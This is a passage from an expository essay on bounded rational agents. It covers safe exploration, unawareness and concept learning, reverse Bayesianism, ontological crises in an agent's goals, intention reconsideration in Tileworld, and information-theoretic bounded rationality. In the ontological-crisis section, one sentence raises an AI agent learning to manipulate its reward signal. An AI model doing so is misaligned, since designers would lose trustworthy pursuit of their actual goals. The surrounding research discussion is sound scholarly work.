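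More careful methods don't remove the danger if they still guarantee finding the best policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter prove the stronger result that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. They assume, roughly, that the agent can never secure a reward close to the maximum. It might therefore always be missing something better, so it has to keep testing actions, including the fatal ones.

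This makes the dogmatic prior harder to dismiss. An agent that expects disaster if it disobeys may be trapped by a false belief, or the danger may be real. Its past observations fit both possibilities equally well, and the experiment that would distinguish them would be disastrous if the threat is real. No fixed rate of exploration suits both cases. A prior that gives real dangers more weight than imaginary ones would help, as would evidence from someone who already knows which dangers are real. Cohen, Catt and Hutter take the second approach with an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor. They guarantee only that the agent will eventually do at least about as well as the mentor.

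## How an agent can come to consider possibilities it lacked

A mentor can help the robot that wrongly expects a locked door by telling it that the door is open, but the same message is useless to the robot whose map can't represent a door there. Economists and philosophers call the second robot's problem unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than thinking it unlikely.

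### Unlikely or never considered

A robot that gives a door a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unlocked also gives it a 999 in 1,000 chance of being locked, and would bet on "unlocked" at long enough odds. But a robot without the concept of a door gives no probability to either. This kind of unawareness is hard to test for in people, because anyone who understands a question about the missing possibility has just become aware of it. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) points out that telling people something may widen the range of possibilities they consider as well as inform them.

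In Leonard Savage's theory of choice, set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an agent must list every possible state of the world and the result of each action in each state. He thought nobody could do this in full even to plan a picnic, so he meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified situations that ignore most distinctions. *Large Worlds* (Huttegger, 2017) applies the idea to learning. An agent is in a small world if it knows the whole structure of its situation, and in a large world if it doesn't know or anticipate everything that might matter.

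Learning methods differ in how much of this structure they need in advance. In fictitious play, a player counts how often each state has occurred and chooses the best reply to those frequencies, so it must start with a list of states, actions and outcomes. Reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from the rewards for an agent's own actions, can work without a list of states, but Huttegger notes that it still assumes the actions and outcomes.

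### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a richer set of concepts

If an agent lacks a concept, it may seem that it could simply learn it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that this is impossible in an important sense. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
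2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it can state, and it has to state them in concepts it already has.
3. So whatever hypothesis it ends up accepting already expresses the new concept, and learning never lets it represent something that it couldn't represent before.

Suppose the robot tests the hypothesis that a door is a stretch of wall that is solid when a lamp is red and open when the lamp is green. To state this, the robot must already be able to represent solid, open, red, green and "when". "Door" is then a short name for something it could already describe. If its map allows only one fixed label per square, "solid" or "open", the robot can't state the hypothesis and so can't test it.

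Fodor accepted that people come to have new concepts. A blow to the head might supply one, just as an engineer might install a better map format, but neither would count as learning. Few everyday words have satisfactory definitions in simpler terms, so his argument suggests that a great many concepts are innate. Most of his readers found that hard to believe and looked for the faulty premise in his argument.

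### How children learn to count

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey argues against the first premise, with number as her main example. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. They hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for three. Over many months they learn what "two" means, then "three" and sometimes "four". Then, often at around age three and a half or four, they work out how to use counting to find the size of any set they can count.

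Carey argues that children start with one mental system that tracks up to three or four individual objects and another that represents approximate amounts. Neither can represent exactly seven. Memorizing the list of number words lets children get past this limit because it gives them a fixed order of words before they know what most of the words mean. Once a child has matched the first few words to small sets, the child can notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. Extending this pattern gives "six" and "seven" their meanings. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

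Defenders of Fodor reply that the last step is a hypothesis like any other. To consider "the next word means one more object", the child must already be able to represent "next" and "one more". Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the child's evidence also fits a system that starts again after some number, as the hours on a clock do. The child must therefore have a bias towards the rule that never starts again, just as the robot needs a bias to predict the doors on the fifth floor. Carey explains convincingly why children don't consider exact large numbers until they have a list of words, but she doesn't show that their minds were unable to construct these numbers.

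The second premise doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses a learner can state and those it has stated. Amy Perfors and colleagues made this distinction in a 2011 tutorial on Bayesian models of child development. A learner's latent hypothesis space contains every hypothesis it could represent, while its explicit hypothesis space contains only those it has formed. They compare the learner to a typewriter, which can produce books that nobody has written yet but can't produce a painting. Fodor's conclusion holds for the latent space, but learning can still add to the explicit one.

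Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of this kind of learning in 2012. Their learner can recognize sets of one, two or three objects, remove an object from a set, move to the next word in the counting list, and use a rule inside itself. It combines these operations into programs, gives shorter programs a higher prior, and judges them by how well they name sets. With little data, the best program only knows "one". With more data, programs that also know "two" and "three" win, and finally this one does:

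> If the set has one object, say "one". Otherwise, remove an object, find the word for what is left, and say the next word on the list.

For three objects, the program removes one, then another, assigns "one" to the last, and moves forward two words in the list to "three". It works for as many objects as the list has words. The learner could also choose programs that start over after a certain number, as a clock does, but they are longer and the data don't favor them.

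Fodor is still partly right under all these replies. The model never goes beyond what its starting operations can express, and it could use a rule inside itself, as the final program requires, from the start. But this limits the model very little, because a very small set of operations is enough to write any computable program. A learner could start with a latent space as broad as Solomonoff's and have considered almost none of the possibilities in it.

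For a bounded agent, the explicit space matters more. Suppose a useful concept takes 40 bits to write using the agent's starting operations. There are about a trillion strings of that length, too many for most agents to try. If the agent has already learned a 25-bit part of the concept and given it a 5-bit name, the description shrinks to 20 bits, leaving only about a million strings to search. Learning the part makes the whole concept easier to find without adding anything to the latent space.

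In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi suggest that children improve their mental programs much as programmers improve code. Programmers want code that is fast, reusable and easy to understand as well as correct, so they write new functions and reorganize old ones. A child who adds 2 and 5 by counting out both groups may later start at 5 and count on two more. This gives the same answer but leaves more capacity for harder problems. The paper is a proposal about how to study children, and it has less direct evidence than the number model.

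*Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* describes a similar change in adults. People first describe an unfamiliar situation by comparing it to something they know and adding caveats. If they meet such situations often enough, it becomes worth changing the features they think in, which the post calls model splintering. A robot that can write "solid when red, open when green" could come to represent doors in this way. A robot limited to fixed labels would need someone to change its map format first.

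### Leaving room for "something else"

The agent has to give a new hypothesis a probability, no matter how the hypothesis arose. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so if she started out undecided, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive whether or not the food was infected.

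Bayes' rule has no step for adding a new hypothesis. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that agents include from the start a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the agent splits it off from the catch-all and gives it part of the catch-all's probability.

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all were true. Suppose the inspector gives "something else" a prior of 10%. If it would never produce five positive tests, she should be almost 100% sure that the kitchen is careless. If it would always produce them, she should give carelessness a probability of only about 0.14%. She can't choose between these figures, or any in between, because "something else" doesn't specify how likely five positive tests are.

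The catch-all's prior is a problem too, and Shimony advised against giving it a number. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggested in 2013 that agents could base this prior on how often they had overlooked something before. If three of the robot's last ten building maps lacked something important, Laplace's rule would give a one in three chance that the next map does too. This is a sensible way to set the prior, but it doesn't determine what the robot should expect to see if its map is incomplete.

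Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that agents can make sense of a full catch-all. To understand "everything else", an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those it cannot describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the idea. She describes someone with a wrapped book who has only heard of novels and poetry. On her view, learning that short stories exist lets this person distinguish between possibilities that "neither a novel nor poems" already covered. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds that an agent can reason about its own unawareness if it has an event that stands for whatever it does not yet understand. Such an agent could, for example, keep some spare battery for surprises.

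### Making room for a newcomer

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that doesn't need a catch-all. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If the newcomer gets probability $p$ and is incompatible with the old hypotheses, each old hypothesis $h$ shrinks in proportion:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = (1-p)\,P_{\text{old}}(h)$$

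Suppose the robot sees a green light on what it takes to be a blank wall. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a camera fault and 0.4 to a reflection. An engineer then adds "there is a door" to its model, with a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of a fault and a reflection fall to 0.48 and 0.32, so a fault is still 1.5 times as likely as a reflection. If the robot later rules out the door, Bayes' rule divides both by 0.8, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø call their rule for adding possibilities reverse Bayesianism because it reverses this kind of update.

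They derive it from the condition that becoming aware of new consequences should not change what a person prefers within the old set of possibilities. But Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities. In the robot's case, it gives no reason for assigning the door 0.2 rather than 0.02.

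When an agent draws objects of unknown kinds, the sampling can help to fix the probability that the next object is of a new kind. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies how reverse Bayesianism applies to such draws. One simple rule comes from a family that Sandy Zabell analysed in 1992. Suppose the robot has carried nine parcels, five boxes and four tubes. The rule adds one imaginary parcel of a new kind, so the next parcel is a box with probability 5/10, a tube with 4/10 and something new with 1/10. If a crate arrives, the probabilities become 5/11 for a box, 4/11 for a tube, 1/11 for another crate and 1/11 for something newer still. The probabilities of a box and a tube stay in the ratio 5 to 4. The agent can use this rule because "a kind I haven't seen" is a clear event even if it can't describe the kind.

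### When a new idea changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails when the new possibility is relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their just being warm friends, than you did before, and this change in the ratio of the two probabilities seems reasonable.

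The rule can also fail when an agent only divides up possibilities it already has. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realize that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would pick a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. To use invented numbers, suppose you first thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language an 80% chance, and you think 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The chance of a thriller rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

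A defender could say that in these cases the agent first adds the new possibility without changing any ratios, and then learns something that does change them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the second. *Unforeseen Evidence* nevertheless proposes a more general rule in which the agent first expands its possibilities and then conditions. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which conditioning changes nothing. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead has the agent first revise its picture of what the possibilities are and then extend its beliefs to the new picture. In response to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani, he argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

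A new idea may also make an agent doubt its whole prior. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several priors in mind and acts on the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of something new can change which one it trusts most, so the agent may seem to violate reverse Bayesianism even if it revised each prior by that rule.

It also matters who raises a new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that an opponent may do so for strategic reasons. If someone selling fire insurance tells you about a hazard you had never heard of, their choice to mention it is also evidence.

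Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This narrower rule seems right, but the agent must judge relevance itself, using concepts it has only just acquired.

### Can an open-minded agent still reach the truth?

Wenmackers and Romeijn use these ideas in their "open-minded Bayesianism." In the "vocal" version, symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood stay in every formula. In the "silent" version, the agent leaves out the catch-all and treats all its probabilities as conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. In both versions, the inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, because the unknown quantities cancel.

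A hybrid version works silently until someone proposes a new hypothesis. It then takes a prior for that hypothesis from the catch-all's share and recalculates everything as if the hypothesis had been there from the start. If the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated gets a prior of 1 in 1,000 among the three hypotheses, its probability rises to about 86%, because contaminated strips would certainly produce five positive tests. The inspector can therefore count the old tests in favour of her new idea, which seems reasonable here.

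Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether such an agent will learn to predict correctly once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. It will, with probability 1, if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but none of these versions guarantees it if they keep arriving. The silent agent fails in the simplest way, because nothing stops it from giving a large probability to one bad new hypothesis after another.

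The hybrid agent can also fail, even though it has only a limited amount of prior probability to assign to new hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent is nearly certain of this. After ten flips, someone proposes a hypothesis made to fit those ten results exactly, which gives heads a 90% chance on the next flip. It fits the past flips 1,024 times better than the fair-coin hypothesis does, so even a prior of 1 in 1,000 rises to a probability of just over one half. The agent's forecast for heads jumps from 50% to about 70%. If the agent halves the prior, the inventor of the hypothesis can make up for it by waiting for one more flip, so a stream of such hypotheses can mislead the agent forever.

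The $\ln(1/w)$ limit on a Bayesian observer's total error doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that every hypothesis contributed to the observer's predictions from the start. The new hypothesis is credited with ten predictions that came too late to help the agent.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's fix ignores how well a new hypothesis fits past data. Their "forward-looking" agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent itself did, so the hypothesis starts with only the prior the agent gives it. The agent still draws all these priors from a fixed total. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They suspect, but have not proved, that the same is true of its predictions about the whole future.

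With this repair, the food inspector's probability that the strips are contaminated would stay at 1 in 1,000 after the first five tests, and she would need five more positive tests to raise it to about 76%. That is a lot of extra evidence to require for a hypothesis that is simple and not tailored to the particular results. A designer might instead give new hypotheses lower priors the longer their descriptions are, as Solomonoff's prior does. A hypothesis that lists the results of twenty coin flips takes about twenty bits to write, so its lower prior would roughly cancel its millionfold advantage in fit. "Every test is positive" takes very few bits, so its prior would be reduced much less.

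None of these rules determines when an agent should look for a new hypothesis or how to find one. Wenmackers and Romeijn expect the search will usually begin when the evidence is very improbable under all the current hypotheses, as with the inspector's five tests.

### Goals stated in the old concepts

Extending a model can also leave an agent unsure what it is trying to achieve. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model.

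One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, as AIXI does with its reward signal, since the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let $\phi(o \mid s)$ be the probability with which a state $s$ of the new model corresponds to a state $o$ of the old one. The value of the new state is then

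$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find $\phi$, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best result of ten searches, each end of the old corridor corresponds to the same end of the new one, and the new middle square corresponds about equally to each of the two old inner squares. The agent's goal becomes the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as expected. If its goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value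 of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5, and it is much less obvious that the designer would have wanted this.

He presents the method as a first attempt that would take too much computation for large models. Even with faster computers, matching predictions wouldn't always preserve what a designer meant. Suppose the delivery robot is told to keep clear of people, and its old model counts any tall moving object as a person. Its new model can tell staff from tall trolleys and can recognize people in wheelchairs. A translation that follows the old categories would make the robot keep clear of trolleys but not of people in wheelchairs.

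## How limited computation shapes the plans an agent considers and revises

An agent can have an adequate model, true beliefs and a clear goal and still miss the best plan. The delivery robot with twelve stops had the shortcut in its model, but it accepted a 38-minute route before its search reached the 31-minute one. More planning time would have helped, but people lock doors and new parcels arrive while the robot plans, so its information goes out of date. It has to decide which plans to consider and when to reconsider the one it has chosen.

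### Plans as a way to save thought

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions help people decide which plans to consider and when to revise them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned his theory into a design for artificial agents. In one of their examples, someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing up everything else she could do at that time. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her late, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there.

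Settling on a plan saves an agent thought only if she doesn't keep reopening the decision, so plans need some stability. They should also be partial, because she can't foresee every detail. She might decide to buy a book and leave open how to pay for it. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the method of payment open. She has to fill in such gaps in time to act.

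In the 1988 design, one component looks for ways to carry out existing plans, and another suggests new options when the surroundings change. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. But an override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions, and the agent then weighs it against the plan it conflicts with.

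The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, so it will sometimes let through options that conflict with the plan and block others that don't.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube along.

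| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is too low | Yes | Turning it up saves far more than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | The thinking cost more than the repair saved |
| The old tube is repairable but would soon fail again | Yes | Rosie keeps the plan, so the thinking was wasted |
| There is a different spare tube on site, and it is worse | No | Rosie loses nothing |
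| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | No | Rosie was right to carry on |

No override can get every case right. A perfect one would have to predict how each deliberation would turn out, and then the agent could skip deliberation and accept every option the override let through. A designer can make the override less sensitive so that Rosie wastes less time reconsidering, but Rosie will then miss more good opportunities. The best setting depends on what Rosie is likely to encounter. If picture tubes are expensive, it may be worth reconsidering whenever Rosie might avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

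### Committed and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of this design in a simulation. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. It earns points for each hole it fills, and new holes keep appearing. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes the rules that the agent followed. In the more sophisticated version, it compared holes by their "likely value":

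$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $\text{dist}(a,h)$ is the distance from the agent to hole $h$, and $\text{dist}(h,t_i)$ is the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. The result is roughly the number of points per step. The override ignored distance and made the agent reconsider if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current target.

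Suppose the agent is heading for a 20-point hole four squares away, and the one tile it needs is three squares from the hole. This hole is worth 20/(4 + 6), or 2 points a step. Now a 30-point hole appears ten squares away, with its tile ten squares beyond it. If the override requires a new hole to score at least 5 points more than the current one, the agent will stop to consider the 30-point hole. But that hole is worth only 30/(10 + 20), or 1 point a step, so the agent wastes time considering it. The agent would ignore a 12-point hole one square away with a tile right beside it, even though that hole would be worth 4 points a step. Lowering the threshold enough for the agent to consider this hole would also make it consider nearly every other hole.

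David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a variant of Tileworld in 1991 to compare agents that reconsidered their plans on a fixed schedule. Their "cautious" agent reconsidered at every tick, while their "bold" agent did so only after finishing its current task. Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering. When the world changed very fast, the cautious agent did best.

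A rough calculation for the delivery robot shows why. Suppose each plan check takes half a minute and leaves the robot with an up-to-date plan. The plan then goes out of date at a random moment, and driving with an outdated plan achieves nothing. If plans last $M$ minutes on average and the robot drives for $T$ minutes between checks, it spends a fraction $M(1-e^{-T/M})/(T+0.5)$ of its time usefully.

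| Minutes between checks | Quiet building (plans last 400 minutes) | Busy building (plans last 10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% |
| 20 | 95% | 42% |
| 60 | 92% | 16% |

In the quiet building, checking once an hour is slightly better than checking every five minutes. In the busy building, checking every five minutes gets more than four times as much done as checking once an hour. Checking every minute is not best in either building, because it takes up a third of the robot's time. Frequent checking therefore helps in a fast-changing world only if each check is quick enough. If checks took no time, the robot should check constantly, and Pollack and Ringuette accepted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple.

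Cariani thinks an override would do better than a timetable because it responds to changes. This is plausible, since a timetable makes the agent deliberate even when nothing has happened, but someone still has to choose the test that triggers the override. Cariani objects that counting points suits only Tileworld, while comparing the overall desirability of two plans would take almost as much computation as deliberating. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no computation. In the example above, nearness could then draw the agent's attention to the 12-point hole. Each added respect can cause more false alarms, so the designer still has to judge which ones to include.

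### Deciding how long to think

In work published around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with its own value. A computation is useful if it leads the agent to choose a better action, and its cost is mainly the time it takes:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \hat{U}_c(a)\Big] - \max_a \hat{U}(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $\hat{U}(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of action $a$, and $\hat{U}_c(a)$ is its estimate after computation $c$. Suppose the robot has its 38-minute route and believes that another minute of search has a 20% chance of finding the 31-minute one. The search would shorten the trip by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 minutes on average, a net saving of 0.4 minutes after subtracting the minute spent searching. If the chance were 10%, the search would lose 0.3 minutes on average, and the robot should set off.

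A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no value, even if it improves the agent's estimates. If the next-best route takes 50 minutes, it is pointless to calculate the length of the 38-minute route to the nearest second. But an agent that values each step of a computation separately can miss a worthwhile search. Suppose two minutes of search have a 50% chance of finding the shorter route, but the first minute alone can't find anything. The full search saves an average of 3.5 minutes of travel and takes two, for a net gain of 1.5 minutes. A robot that considers one minute at a time will calculate a loss for the first minute and never start.

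As with Good's type II rationality, working out when to stop also takes time, so the robot would have to decide whether that was worthwhile, then whether making that decision was worthwhile, and so on. At some point it has to act without calculating whether to calculate. Bratman's answer, in a passage Cariani quotes, is that people mostly reconsider out of habit. On this view, sticking with a plan without thinking about it is rational if it comes from a general habit that is reasonable to have.

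A Tileworld agent by Martijn Schut and colleagues is an example of such a habit, although they describe it as reasoning about reasoning. The agent estimates how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated and divides its average distance from all squares by that number. It reconsiders its plan if its distance from its target is larger than the result. If the target is 6 squares away and the average distance is 12, three new holes make the agent reconsider, but one doesn't. The rule ignores how many points the holes are worth. Cariani describes it as a basic test of the environment, which seems right. It takes little enough computation to stop the regress because its designers decided in advance what the agent should look at.

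### A default policy and the cost of leaving it

Another approach leaves the steps of thinking out of the model and limits how far thinking can change what the agent does. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, start with an agent that has a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability of each plan before any deliberation. Deliberation changes this to a new policy $p$. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write the quantity that $p$ maximizes as

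$$F_\beta[p] = \mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is the expected utility under the new policy. The KL divergence of that policy from the default stands for the cost of deliberation. A larger $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move away from the default. To get the best policy, multiply each plan's default probability by $e^{\beta U(x)}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

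$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Suppose the robot has three plans with default probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and utilities of 1, 2 and 5.

| $\beta$ | Usual plan (utility 1) | Second plan (utility 2) | Best plan (utility 5) | Expected utility | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 1.40 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.74 | 5.7 |
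| 3 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 98.3% | 4.94 | 9.7 |

At $\beta = 0$ the robot just follows its default. At $\beta = 1$ it makes some use of the utilities but still chooses the best plan less than one time in twenty. At $\beta = 3$ it nearly always chooses the best plan.

The default still matters at $\beta = 3$. If the best plan had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the robot would choose it only 5.3% of the time. The formula works like Bayes' rule, with $e^{\beta U(x)}$ in place of the likelihood, so if the best plan had started at zero, no value of $\beta$ would help. (The same formula appears in the training of language models.)

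An agent can get this policy by random search. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that draws candidate plans from its default distribution until one is good enough, much like Simon's house seller waiting for an acceptable offer. The test is partly random, so worse plans sometimes pass, but less often at higher $\beta$. In the three-plan example, an agent that accepts each candidate with probability $e^{\beta(U-5)}$ chooses exactly as in the table. It inspects about 45 candidates on average at $\beta = 1$ and about 980 at $\beta = 3$.

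In a simulation with a million possible plans, Ortega and colleagues found that the amount of search rose roughly in proportion to this parameter, while the quality of the chosen plan improved by less and less. The number of plans didn't matter as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same. An agent can therefore choose well even when it has too many plans to examine, if its default makes good plans likely enough to come up.

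### Does KL divergence measure the cost of thinking?

Ortega and Braun justify their measure with physics. All information processing happens in a physical system, and changing that system's state takes work. They imagine a gas in a box that represents a uniform distribution over a range of possibilities. Halving the range means squeezing the gas into half the space. Each halving corresponds to one bit and, in the ideal case, takes the same amount of work, so the total work is proportional to the number of bits.

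The physical argument gives an ideal minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work per bit for a single molecule at room temperature, which is negligible compared with what a robot's computer uses. But a designer needs to know how long a particular program will take on a particular machine.

KL divergence can be a poor measure of how much computation an agent uses to choose a plan. If a robot starts with all 479,001,600 orders for its twelve deliveries equally likely, the divergence from settling on one is 28.8 bits, whether the robot reads the order from a note or spends an hour working it out. If an hour of thought only confirms the default policy, the divergence is zero. The divergence depends only on the agent's choice probabilities before and after, so it doesn't measure how hard it was to get from one to the other.

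The formula also doesn't always describe the best use of a given amount of search. At $\beta = 1$, the random search inspects about 45 candidates and gets an expected utility of 1.40, while an agent that drew 45 candidates and kept the best would get about 2.12. The random search can stop early and doesn't need to compare candidates with each other, but these advantages matter only on some machines.

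Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to interpret the quantities in the theory. Ortega and Lee treat the formula as an observer's description of an agent that tries to maximize utility but runs out of resources. To the observer, the agent's interrupted planning looks as if it were balancing utility against information costs. This avoids the regress, because the agent never reasons about the cost of thinking. But Ortega and Lee also point out that any policy is optimal for some objective, so a match between an agent's behaviour and the formula is weak evidence about how the agent thinks.

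They also show that the same policy is the best one for an agent facing an imaginary adversary, which can reduce the payoff of any plan but incurs a steeply rising penalty for doing so. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the adversary would take 3.8 from the best plan and 0.8 from the second, and add 0.2 to the usual one, leaving all three worth 1.2. An agent might therefore stay close to its default because it lacks computing power or because it is cautious, and an observer couldn't tell which from its choices alone.

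The formula is most useful for calculating how much an agent's default policy restricts it. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) expresses the limit as a maximum number of bits by which deliberation can change that policy, so the restriction can be calculated regardless of how much computation those bits actually require.

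### Saving the results of earlier thought

If the default restricts what an agent can find, improving the default can help more than a faster processor. Suppose the robot once did the long search and saved the best of its three plans, so that the default probabilities are now 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. At $\beta = 1$ it chooses the best plan 97.9% of the time instead of 4.5%, and the random search inspects two candidates on average instead of 45.

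*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) examines this effect more generally. An expert chess player sees almost immediately what a novice would have to calculate. Chess engines can store the results of positions with few pieces left, and a neural network that has learned from an engine's search can play strongly without searching as it chooses its moves. In each case, a person or machine did the work earlier. Sunehag adds that saved results take work to store and maintain, so whether they are worth keeping depends on the tasks still to come. For example, a saved route isn't worth keeping if the robot is about to move to another building.

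### Anchoring as a sensible use of limited thought

Psychologists have used similar reasoning to explain apparent mistakes in human thinking. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. This effect, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it, is called anchoring.

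In 2018, Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust step by step, stopping when further steps aren't worth the effort. In a simplified example, suppose the anchor is 20 points off, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of each adjustment counts the same as one point of error. Four adjustments give the lowest total, 1.25 points of error plus 4 of effort. If each adjustment instead takes four points of effort, two adjustments are best and leave an error of 5 points. Someone pressed for time should therefore stay closer to the anchor. Lieder and colleagues used their model to account for this and other known effects on anchoring.

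This is an example of resource-rational analysis, which *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends. The approach's main assumption is that the mind makes nearly the best use of its limited resources. In the earlier "rational analysis", which John Anderson introduced in 1990, researchers looked for behaviour that suited a person's goals and environment, but they had no particular guidance on what to do when they couldn't find a good fit. In the newer approach, researchers respond to a poor fit by looking for a mental limit or a demand on mental resources, adding it to the model and testing the new predictions.

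Critics of optimality in psychology, including Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis in 2012, have objected that researchers can tune such models until almost any behaviour looks optimal. Bowers and Davis were criticising Bayesian psychology in general, but the objection also applies here, because a suitable penalty for each adjustment can make almost any amount of leftover error in the example above optimal. The explanation is also more convincing about where people stop than about where they start, because a number from a wheel of fortune is irrelevant to an estimate about the United Nations.

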